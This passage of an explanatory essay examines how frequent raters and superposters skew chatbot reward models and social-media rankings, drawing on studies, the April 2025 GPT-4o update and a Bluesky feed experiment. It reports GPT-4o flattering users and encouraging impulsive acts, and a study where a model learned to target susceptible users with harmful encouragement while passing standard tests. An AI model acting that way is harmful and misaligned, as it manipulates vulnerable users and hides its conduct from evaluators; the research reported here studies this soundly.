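The data also included people who gave no hearts. The reward model treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, although many of those answers must have gone to satisfied people who never use hearts. This is less of a problem when some subjects get fewer hearts than others. If nobody gives hearts for tax advice, all four answers to a tax question get low scores, but the highest-scoring one still wins. The heart-givers' taste largely decides which one that is, because the reward model has little other information about which is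 better. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

The account gives the number of messages, conversations and prompts, but not the number of people. The 100,000 hearts could have come from 100,000 users or from a few thousand enthusiasts. The same uncertainty affects the test with real users. In the team's calculation, each version answered a million prompts, so the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The team treated each prompt as an independent event, which would be reasonable if each came from a different person. But if the moderate group included one user who gave 100 hearts, that user alone could account for its whole advantage of about 97. The aggressive version's 280 extra hearts are harder to attribute to chance, but they could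 still have come from the same people giving hearts more often.

The link between giving hearts and returning suggests that hearts carry some information about satisfaction, although people who already like a chatbot may simply be more likely to do both. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which ten earlier versions received hearts, and Han and colleagues recommend using the reward model, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. The users who give hearts would then influence that decision as well as the training.

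### How a share of ratings becomes a score

The Bradley–Terry formula, described at the start, turns a gap between two scores into the chance that one answer beats the other. When developers train a reward model, they run the formula backwards, from recorded choices to a gap. If raters chose Y over X *a* times and X over Y *b* times, the gap that makes those choices most probable is:

score of Y − score of X = ln(*a* / *b*)

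Here ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives a gap of 0, a three-to-one majority gives 1.10, and a 99-to-1 majority gives 4.60.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and can answer in two styles, X or Y. Most users mildly prefer X, but a small group strongly prefers Y and rates answers far more often. Each rating counts as a vote for X or Y.

| | Prefer X | Prefer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,500 | 500 |
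| Strength of preference | mild | strong |
| Share who rate | 1% | 60% |
| Ratings from each rater | 1 | 10 |
| Total ratings | 95 | 3,000 |

Style Y gets 3,000 of the 3,095 ratings, or 97 percent, so the gap is ln(3,000 / 95), or 3.45 points in favour of Y. If each of the 10,000 users had voted once for their favourite style, the gap would have been 2.94 points in favour of X. The reward model trained on the volunteered ratings predicts that a user will choose Y 97 percent of the time, even though 95 percent of users prefer X.

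The size of the gap matters once a developer mixes several scores. If the developer gives this score a weight of 0.3 and a helpfulness score a weight of 0.7, style Y wins unless X leads by more than 1.48 points on helpfulness. With a lead of that size, annotators would prefer X about 81 percent of the time. A few hundred persistent raters can therefore outweigh a clear judgement from the annotators, even though their score has less than half the weight of the helpfulness score.

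The same gap of 3.45 could arise in different ways. Perhaps 97 percent of users slightly prefer Y and vote for it every time. Perhaps every user likes Y much better but picks X by mistake 3 percent of the time. Or, as in the example, 5 percent of users prefer Y and keep pressing the button. Breadth explains the result in the first case, intensity in the second and repetition in the third, but the reward model gives Y the same score in all three. The formula was designed for noisy choices between items that each have one true score, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

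*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what training produces when no single set of scores fits the data. The reward model matches the recorded shares of wins as closely as it can, and it fits most closely the pairs that people compared most often. Frequent raters may therefore also have influence through what they choose to ask the chatbot. Their requests make up more of the data, so the reward model is likely to be most accurate about the kinds of answer they care about.

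Equal participation would not solve the whole problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study a population in which every user makes the same number of comparisons. They describe standard training as modeling a "mythical user", whose single set of preferences best explains everyone's choices, and ask how much average benefit real users lose as a result. In their model, benefits range from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. When β is 5, a person who would get a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time.

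If each user makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can do better than the optimum divided by

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is 2.53, so users could get only about 39 percent of the best achievable average benefit, however many took part. This happens because people's choices barely reflect very high stakes, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. Standard RLHF can do worse, especially when developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point, as they usually do. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Unequal rating adds a separate error.

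*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that even a single user's ratings can alter a model's behaviour for everyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how ratings can mislead a company both in training a model and in deciding whether to release it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

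The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of users' feedback, a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

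Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no specific test. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts because users liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

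By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good.

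The A/B test was a weak check on the training because it relied on some of the same evidence. Its measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If training makes a model better at earning a thumbs up, that model will tend to do better on a test that counts thumbs up, whether or not it serves people well. There were few expert testers, but they were looking for something the ratings didn't measure.

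Either a small group of frequent raters or millions of people who each liked a little praise could have pushed the model towards flattery, so the incident doesn't show that a few users caused the problem. The favourable A/B test fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. If the taste for praise was widespread, limiting each person's influence would not have prevented the update, because one vote per user would also have favoured flattery.

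### When a model can tell its users apart

In the example of styles X and Y, everyone gets the same style, so one group must lose. But chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to, so a small group can affect the answers it gets without outvoting anyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time.

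In one set of conversations, Williams and colleagues had simulated users ask a therapist-like chatbot about harmful behaviour that tempted them, such as drug use. Some users were susceptible and approved of answers that encouraged the behaviour, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also received background about each user that hinted at how independent or gullible the person was. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them and repeated the process.

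Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving other users appropriate advice, because this earned the most approval overall. It scored about the same as before the training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful answers. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data.

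Counting people instead of ratings would not have prevented this, because the susceptible users had no more than their share of the votes and the majority never saw the harmful answers they might have objected to. The experiment is a warning about what can happen. It doesn't measure how real users behave, because language models played the users and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would respond. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback isn't representative, but argue that the result requires only a small minority of real people to behave this way.

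Ratings of Claude give some support for that assumption. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to find rated conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but may reward harm that they don't notice.

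A lab's training need not pass on the preference for harmful answers found in raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers of this kind, generated up to 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select the best. This hardly changed the share of harmful answers, so the reward model favoured them less than raw thumbs ratings would suggest but didn't reliably discourage them.

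### How much flattery is in the data, and what feedback adds

If people generally prefer to hear that they are right, models trained on their choices will learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three public datasets of human choices between answers. They used a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user, then checked whether people had chosen the answer that agreed with them more.

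| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. It also varied with the subject. When users made unjustified moral claims or claims about other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable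 one.

These results count against the idea that human feedback always pushes models strongly towards flattery. They are less reassuring about thumbs ratings, because someone rating a single flattering answer can't compare it with a more honest one. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to volunteered feedback, since its visitors choose to take part, and it had the strongest preference for agreement with unjustified moral claims. Self-selection may not be the reason, because the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Even a slight preference in the data can become a marked habit in the model, as happened with "bye" at Meta.

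Feedback also tells developers things they could not easily find out otherwise. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than its predecessor. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, very few people voted on the AI comments, but their negative votes were usually fair. Of the comments they voted down, 71 percent were false alarms, trivial points or unreasonable demands.

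Researchers disagree about the usefulness of people's spontaneous reactions during a chat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls these reactions informative about users but noisy as training data. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, so some of the praise may reward a model for complying with a toxic request.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that much of the apparent noise in user feedback comes from the way researchers measure improvement. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked two models to improve each answer, once with the objection and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the objection and 70 percent without it, compared with 53 and 26 percent for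 the smaller model.

An AI judge then compared the two improved versions. When only the version written with the user's objection had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. Labs that rely on AI judges to decide whether feedback helps could therefore discard corrections that only users were able to supply. The improvement rates on real conversations are approximate, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts. But the benefit also appeared in a test where the researchers had put errors into the answers themselves, so they knew what a correct repair looked like.

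These were written objections, which give a model much more information than a thumbs-down alone. One clear explanation of a mistake can improve the answer for everyone who asks the same question, even if few people send one. But before the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to remove objections that expressed only a personal preference, such as that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. Their automatic filter classified only 48 percent of the objections as ones that should change the answer for everyone.

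## How recommender systems turn a few users' activity into everyone's feed

Social media companies were learning from users' feedback well before anyone trained a chatbot on thumbs ratings. Their recommender systems, the software that picks the posts each person sees, learn from what people like, share and comment on. Outsiders know more about these systems than about chatbot training because they can often see who posts and who reacts. In one case, researchers built the ranking software themselves and tested it on 2,000 people.

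### How an early lead grows, and when it fades

A social media feed runs in a loop. The system uses people's reactions to predict which posts will attract more reactions, and it ranks those posts higher. People then react mostly to posts near the top, because those are the ones they see, and the system uses these reactions in the next ranking.

In an invented example, two posts are equally appealing, and one in ten people who see either post reacts to it. Post A starts with 12 interactions, but ten are comments by one very active user. Post B starts with 8, each from a different person. The system puts the post with more interactions on top. In each round, 1,000 new readers arrive, and 900 see the top post while 100 see the other.

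| | Post A | Post B | A's share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions at the start | 12 (from 3 people) | 8 (from 8 people) | 60% |
| New interactions in round 1 | 90 | 10 | |
| Total after round 1 | 102 | 18 | 85% |
| New interactions in round 2 | 90 | 10 | |
| Total after round 2 | 192 | 28 | 87% |

Readers like the posts equally, but A ends up with almost seven times as many interactions. If the system had counted people instead of interactions, B would have started ahead by 8 to 3 and taken the top spot.

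The loop also makes it hard to see where the lead came from. After two rounds, 183 people have reacted to A, and the active user's ten comments make up only 5 percent of its interactions. An analyst who measured the concentration of activity at that point would find it low, even though one user had decided the outcome.

Whether A's share rises or falls depends on its share of the new interactions:

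A's share of new interactions = (views of A × chance of a reaction to A) / (views of A × chance of a reaction to A + views of B × chance of a reaction to B)

Here that is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90 percent, and A's overall share moves towards 90 percent wherever it starts. If A had started with 98 of 100 interactions, its share would have fallen to 94 percent after one round and 93 percent after two. The same loop can therefore make popularity more or less unequal, depending on how unequal it was at the start.

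The early lead fades if both posts get the same number of views. A's share drops from 60 percent to 52 percent after one round and 51 percent after two. If the system instead allocates views in proportion to past interactions, A's share stays at about 60 percent. Discarding old interactions doesn't reduce A's share on its own, because A also gets most of the new ones.

A better post can overtake a worse one if the system ranks by reactions per view. Suppose 900 people see A and 10 percent react, while 100 people see B and 30 percent react. After this round, A still leads by 102 total interactions to 38, so a system that counts totals keeps it on top. B would narrow that gap only if its viewers reacted at more than nine times the rate of A's. But a system that ranks by rate would move B up in the next round.

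Simulations of recommender systems have also produced mixed results. In one from 2021, popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than people's tastes justify, declined over time. The arithmetic above shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it happens on any real platform. Whether it does depends on how unequal people's activity is, how the ranking uses that activity and whether people change their behaviour in response to what they see.

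### Many readers, few writers

A small minority of users produces most of the political content on social media, while most people read and say little. Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, call this the production–consumption gap and describe it as consistent across periods, platforms and cultures. They worry that citizens and researchers mistake the visible posts for public opinion. Iyer (2025) reports in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* that the team suggests showing how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, so that silent readers are also counted.

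Before the 2020 US election, about 70 percent of American social media users told the Pew Research Center that they never or rarely posted about political and social issues, while 9 percent said they often did, according to AEI's *The Twitter Electorate Isn’t the Real Electors*. The frequent posters tended to be strongly Democratic or strongly Republican, so moderates were under-represented.

To study the gap as it formed, Oswald and two colleagues also had 520 Americans discuss 20 political topics over four weeks in six private Reddit groups of up to 100 members each. Y94's *Study finds a small minority dominates online political debates* (2025) reports that 331 of them posted at least once and that a handful wrote most of the 5,819 comments. The average was about 11 comments per participant, but some people wrote more than 100. The groups were small and only weeks old, so unequal participation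 doesn't require a huge platform. But Oswald told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that "you need a certain group size" before the inequality shows.

The most prolific participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics who had described themselves as likely to comment, according to a press release on the German science news service idw. Interest in politics is a form of strong feeling, but habitual commenting is closer to a personality trait. The experiment also tested whether paying people would draw in quiet members. The press release says that payments broadened participation but reduced the inequality only moderately, while Y94 reports that payments of up to $40 barely increased participation.

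Silent members also found the discussions more toxic and less constructive than the active commenters did. But participants who saw the setting as polarized or toxic also posted more often, so hostility may drive some people away and draw others in.

People whose comments received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to take part again. This correlation fits the idea of a loop in which early approval encourages people to be more active, which gives them more chances to be seen. But good commenters may just be people who enjoy commenting.

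### What ranking does with unequal activity

Simulations give the clearest evidence that a few very active users can change what a recommender system shows to others. One research team studied political comments by German social media users and found that hyperactive users became opinion leaders and influenced which subjects came up. The team then trained recommender systems on simulated political networks. Some used collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked, and others used deep learning. Both kinds recommended different things depending on whether the data and the method accounted for hyperactive behaviour. The team could also manipulate the recommendations by placing hyperactive users at well-chosen points in the network. Because the networks were simulated, the results don't show how much hyperactive users change recommendations on a real platform.

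Ranking by engagement changes what people see on real platforms. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected with those users would have seen in chronological order. The selected posts were modestly more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents.

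Those results don't establish whether a few hyperactive users or many ordinary ones were responsible, and the same is true of the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A reaction also doesn't show that someone wanted to see the post. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for people's stated values.

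Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, describe a 2016 internal Facebook presentation on large German political groups. Extremist content was thriving in more than a third of these groups, and a subset of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence there. According to the presentation, Facebook's recommendation tools were responsible for 64 percent of all decisions to join extremist groups. A few users could thus strongly influence a group, and the software then brought in new members.

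### Facebook's "Sparing Sharing"

In 2017, Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had previously run Netflix's recommendation system, led a Facebook team that tried to weaken this effect. Facebook's ranking relied on engagement, so a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than one who interacted with 15. The team proposed reducing the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured, and called the idea Sparing Sharing.

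The team favored the change partly because hyperactive accounts were, on average, far more partisan than normal users. Some were active up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were automated or run by several people in shifts. Facebook's data scientists thought the change would also make the platform harder for spammers and foreign governments to manipulate. Content popular on the far right and far left would lose the most reach, and people in the middle would gain influence.

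Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other senior executives objected. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became super-sharers to promote their cookies, and argued that holding back the platform's most dedicated users would be unfair. Kaplan later told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Executives also worried that several of the proposed changes would affect conservatives more than others. Uribe agreed that proposals like his did so in the United States but said the opposite was true in other countries.

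The Girl Scout objection has some merit, because a count of interactions can't distinguish an enthusiastic troop from a room of paid operators. But Sparing Sharing would only have reduced the extra reach that the ranking gave the girls for being so active. They could still have posted, and their friends could still have seen the posts.

The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 percent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked them not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left the company within the year.

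Horwitz and Seetharaman don't give the formula, so the effect of the cut is uncertain. Suppose each user's influence is proportional to their number of interactions, and the original proposal would have discounted the busiest users by 90 percent. A user with 1,500 interactions would then have counted as 150, or ten times as much as a user with 15. With a discount one-fifth as strong, or 18 percent, the busier user would have counted as 1,230, or 82 times as much. Under these assumptions, Facebook would have accepted the principle of discounting its busiest users but kept most of the inequality in influence.

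Facebook partly kept a related idea, making some effort to promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users and not only from partisans. This resembles the principle behind Community Notes, the user-written notes on X. But Horwitz and Seetharaman report no measurement of how either change affected people's feeds, so their account shows how the company argued about the trade-off but not whether the changes worked.

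### The Bluesky experiment

Researchers who wanted to test such a remedy used to need a platform's cooperation. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to run an experiment over eight weeks around the US presidential election of November 2024. They recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and assigned each at random to one of three feeds:

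- The newest-first feed showed the most recent posts at the top and served as the control.
- The engagement feed imitated large platforms. It took the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, and favoured those most like the posts that the user had engaged with before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement ranking but changed the order of political posts.

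Participants agreed to use their assigned feed, log in twice a day, engage at least three times a week and answer a weekly survey. Of the 1,834 people who opened their feed, 1,475 completed the study. A slightly larger share dropped out of the newest-first group (21.8 percent) than out of the other two, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the results held when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding people.

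#### Frequent posters or extreme ones?

Press accounts disagree about what the new feed demoted. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that it only demoted the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies and did not moderate content. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* says that it demoted both very frequent posters and toxic posts, and promoted constructive ones.

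The paper's supplement supports the university. For political posts, the ranking used a weighted sum:

score = α × (chance that the post is toxic) + β × (chance that it is constructive) + γ × (1 if the author is a superposter, otherwise 0)

The researchers weighted the ranking so that toxicity and superposting lowered a post's rank and constructiveness raised it. Google's Perspective software estimated toxicity and constructiveness from the post's wording. Superposters were accounts that posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the busiest 1 percent. The count restarted every day, so someone who wrote about the same subject daily but stayed within the limit avoided the penalty.

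The feed therefore penalized frequent posters directly, but it didn't measure how extreme anyone's politics were. Brady and colleagues told the journal's referees that they expected the filters to remove extreme posts because the most extreme users also post the most and are the most toxic. The experiment can't isolate the effect of limiting frequent posters because the feed also moved toxic posts down, whoever had written them. If people saw fewer toxic posts, either change could be the reason.

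The adjustments for wording could be small. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for purely toxic wording, and 1.02, for purely constructive wording. If the software gave a post with 1,000 likes an 80 percent chance of being toxic and a 10 percent chance of being constructive, a post with those chances reversed would need about 750 likes to tie with it. In the pilot, 2.9 percent of all posts were toxic, compared with 4.3 percent of the top 250 under engagement ranking and 2.8 percent of the top 250 under the new ranking.

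In their exchange with the referees, Brady and colleagues distinguished a feed that represents what people post from one that represents the people on the platform. The first kind follows posting volume, so the busiest accounts take up most of it. The newest-first feed is close to this. Their goal was the second kind, which gives similar space to busy and quiet accounts. This is closer to breadth, although it still leaves out people who never post.

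#### What people saw

The engagement feed showed people more political, moralized and toxic posts than the newest-first feed did. Northwestern University reports that the largest increases, in moral outrage and political content, were roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3 percent, so the 80 percent figure probably refers to outrage.

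Popularity across the platform accounted for much of the toxicity. At the peak, 15.8 percent of posts from outside people's networks were toxic, compared with 10.0 percent of posts from accounts they followed. This fits the example of posts A and B, since strangers' reactions put a post in front of people who did not follow its author.

The new feed showed fewer toxic, moralized, negative and political posts than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. One referee pointed out that some of this follows from the design, since the new feed was built to demote toxic posts. Before the election, the new feed also showed more posts about social groups than the engagement feed and less positive emotion, but after the election it showed more positive emotion.

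The researchers designed the new feed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Their follow-up analyses found two likely reasons. About 10 percent of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, and engagement ranking pushed these up. Superposters were also both more constructive and more toxic on average than other authors. In the engagement feed, the software gave their posts an average 19.5 percent chance of being constructive, compared with 15.9 percent for everyone else's. Demoting the busiest accounts therefore removed some well-argued political commentary as well as insults.

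#### What people believed

Every week, participants estimated how common various kinds of posts were on Bluesky and how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. The researchers compared the first estimates with the platform's actual posts and the second with what participants themselves considered acceptable.

| | Engagement feed compared with newest-first | New feed compared with engagement feed |
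|---|---|---|
| Perceived share of toxic posts | 3.8 points lower before the election, no clear difference after | No clear difference |
| Perceived acceptability of toxic posts to others (100-point scale) | 5.2 points lower before, 4.8 lower after | 3.4 points higher before, 3.1 higher after (the latter could be chance) |
| Strength of views on six political issues | No clear difference | No clear difference |

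People who saw more toxic posts thus believed, at least before the election, that such posts were rarer, and they thought other users disapproved of them more. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Northwestern's press release quotes William Brady, who led the study, as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but the figures in the supplement indicate that users of the engagement feed underestimated how acceptable others found them. Kellogg Insight reports this correctly and gives Brady's possible explanation that toxic posts often provoke fights, which suggest that people object.

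The new feed made these judgements of acceptability more accurate. It had no clear effect on estimates of how common toxic posts were, which were badly wrong in every group. Even people with the newest-first feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 30 percentage points, though part of this gap may be because participants defined toxicity more broadly than the software did. Changing the ranking moved these estimates by less than four points, so most of the misperception must have other causes.

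The engagement feed also led people to think that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more, particularly after the election. It did not make people's own positions on abortion, immigration, guns and other issues measurably more extreme.

#### Enjoyment, and the missing link in the loop

After the election, users of the new feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did, and they logged in about as often. Brady concluded that platforms can limit a few extreme users without spoiling the experience for everyone else. The enjoyment result supports this, at least for a feed that still starts from engaging posts. The login figures are weaker evidence, because participants had agreed to log in twice a day and might have behaved differently if they had been free to leave.

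For the loop to continue, what people see must affect what they do next. Brady and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind. People with the engagement feed were no more likely to like, share or write divisive posts, and one supplementary analysis found that toxic posts made up a slightly smaller share of the posts they engaged with. But participants engaged with divisive posts so rarely that the estimates were imprecise. For most kinds of content, the data rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of 50 to 70 percent or a rise of 100 to 175 percent. One referee noted that people in earlier studies had generally clicked on what their feeds showed them.

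Another reason the experiment could not show a complete loop is that the engagement feed drew on the most popular posts across Bluesky, and the participants were a tiny fraction of Bluesky's users. Even if they had changed their behaviour, they would have had little effect on which posts became popular. The experiment is strong evidence that engagement ranking combined with unequal activity distorts what people see, but it does not establish how much the distortion reinforces itself over time.

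Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short time for habits to change. On a platform with a different political balance, the same penalty on frequent posters could affect one side more than the other, as Facebook's executives feared.

### When very active users help everyone else

Very active users can distort recommendations, but in 2025 researchers found that data from those with niche tastes improved recommendations for mainstream users too. A developer who discards very active users' data, or shrinks it to the same size as everyone else's, could therefore make the system worse for the mainstream users they meant to protect.

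Suppose a film service has 1,000 customers who have each rated five well-known films, and one enthusiast who has rated 2,000, including hundreds of obscure ones. The 1,000 customers' ratings show which films are popular but give almost no information about which little-known thriller might suit someone who enjoyed a famous one. The enthusiast's ratings link famous films to obscure ones, and a customer with ordinary tastes can benefit from those links without sharing the enthusiast's preferences.

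The enthusiast's ratings are useful for learning how films relate to each other, which is different from letting the enthusiast decide which films appear on everyone's front page. If the service counts each rating as a vote for the front page, the enthusiast has 400 times as many votes as an ordinary customer. It could instead learn the connections between films from all 2,000 ratings, then choose the front page by counting each customer once. The superposters' constructive writing on Bluesky raises a similar problem, because a penalty based only on how often someone posts applies to their best posts as well as their worst.

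### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot users don't normally see which answers other people liked, so a popular answer can't attract a crowd the way post A did, and nobody gets upvotes for rating a lot. The loop in a chatbot runs through training. Ratings change the model, which then gives different answers, and users can rate only those. Meta's chatbot went through most of this loop once, when training on hearts made it say goodbye more often.

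Chatbot training has some protection against the simplest form of runaway popularity. A reward model usually estimates how often people prefer an answer or give it a thumbs-up, which is more like reactions per view than total reactions. Suppose a chatbot writes 900 answers in style A and 100 in style B, and users give a thumbs-up to one in a hundred answers in each style. Style A gets nine thumbs-ups and style B gets one, but the rates are equal, so style A gains nothing from being more common.

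The same method lets a few people easily sway the scores of rare styles. If one enthusiast gives a thumbs-up to five more answers in style B, its rate rises from 1 percent to 6 percent. Five more thumbs-up for style A would raise its rate from 1 percent to only about 1.6 percent. A developer who wants to keep unusual but useful kinds of answer therefore also has to check how many people produced their scores.

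Asking users to choose between two answers gives both the same exposure, and A's early lead faded under that condition. But this only works while the model still produces both styles. Once training has made style B rare, most pairs will contain two versions of style A, and few users will get a chance to choose B. Developers can prevent this by generating varied answers for some comparisons. They can also compare new models' answers with those of older models that had different styles.

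Feeds and chatbots also share a slower loop, which occurs when users leave. If a change in style drives away the users who dislike it, the next round of ratings comes from a group that likes it more, and approval rises although nobody has changed their mind. In Google's study, developers who complained more were slightly less likely to return, which is weak evidence that dissatisfied users leave. No AI company is known to have published data that would show whether approval rises as a result.

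The Bluesky penalty held back people who supplied the posts that others read. It has no exact equivalent in a chatbot, because the model writes the answers and users only rate them or object. Bluesky users who dislike a ranking can also switch to another feed, including one that ignores popularity. A chatbot user can adjust the tone with instructions, but the ratings that shaped the underlying model still affect the answers.

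## The arguments for counting intensity and for counting people

In the example of the 10,000 users, style Y won 97 percent of the volunteered votes, although 9,500 users preferred style X. Political theorists and economists were arguing about such cases long before chatbots. Some think 500 people who care a great deal should sometimes prevail over 9,500 who hardly care, while others think each person should count once. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed looking at how serious the interests at stake are, which can differ from how strongly anyone feels about them.

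### An indifferent majority and a passionate minority

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, use an example to show why giving way to intensity can seem obviously right. Two couples are deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and talk. The others would lose little by letting him have his way, and refusing him could spoil the evening.

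Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) discusses the same problem in politics. Under majority rule, 51 people who slightly prefer one policy outvote 49 who desperately want another. Dahl thought that even people who normally accept majority rule might find this intolerable, and that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

Kendall and Carey object that Dahl gave no moral reason for making an exception and appealed to stability instead. Stability is a reason to give way to minorities that can cause trouble, and the people with the most at stake may not be able to. A company that wants to avoid a revolt will listen to customers who threaten to cancel their subscriptions, but it has much less reason to listen to users who suffer quietly.

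Dahl also doubted that any rule could solve the problem. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, cites his conclusion that neither the US Senate nor the courts' power to strike down laws solves it. The Senate gives extra weight to voters in small states whether or not they feel strongly. Dahl put more trust in values that nearly all citizens share, which keep most disputes within tolerable limits. He thought democracy could not cope with two equally large and equally passionate camps, as in the American Civil War. Weighting votes by intensity wouldn't help there, since the two sides would still be tied.

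Henry Mayo, another political theorist of the period, agreed that letting a bare majority of lukewarm people overrule a slightly smaller group of passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. But he called the case artificial and thought it would rarely arise except for "alienated or permanent" minorities. That exception is large, and it includes people who use screen readers, which read text aloud, because they will be outnumbered in every vote on how a chatbot should lay out its answers. Counting people equally can seem fair when the losers of one vote win the next, but it is much harder to defend to people who lose every time.

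### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians can offer the moral reason that Kendall and Carey found missing in Dahl. They hold that the right choice produces the most total wellbeing, so a large gain to a few people can outweigh small losses to many. They also see this as a form of equality. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle made no sense unless one person's happiness counted for exactly as much as the same amount of another's, and he cited Jeremy Bentham's dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Because equal amounts of happiness count equally, people with more at stake have more effect on the total.

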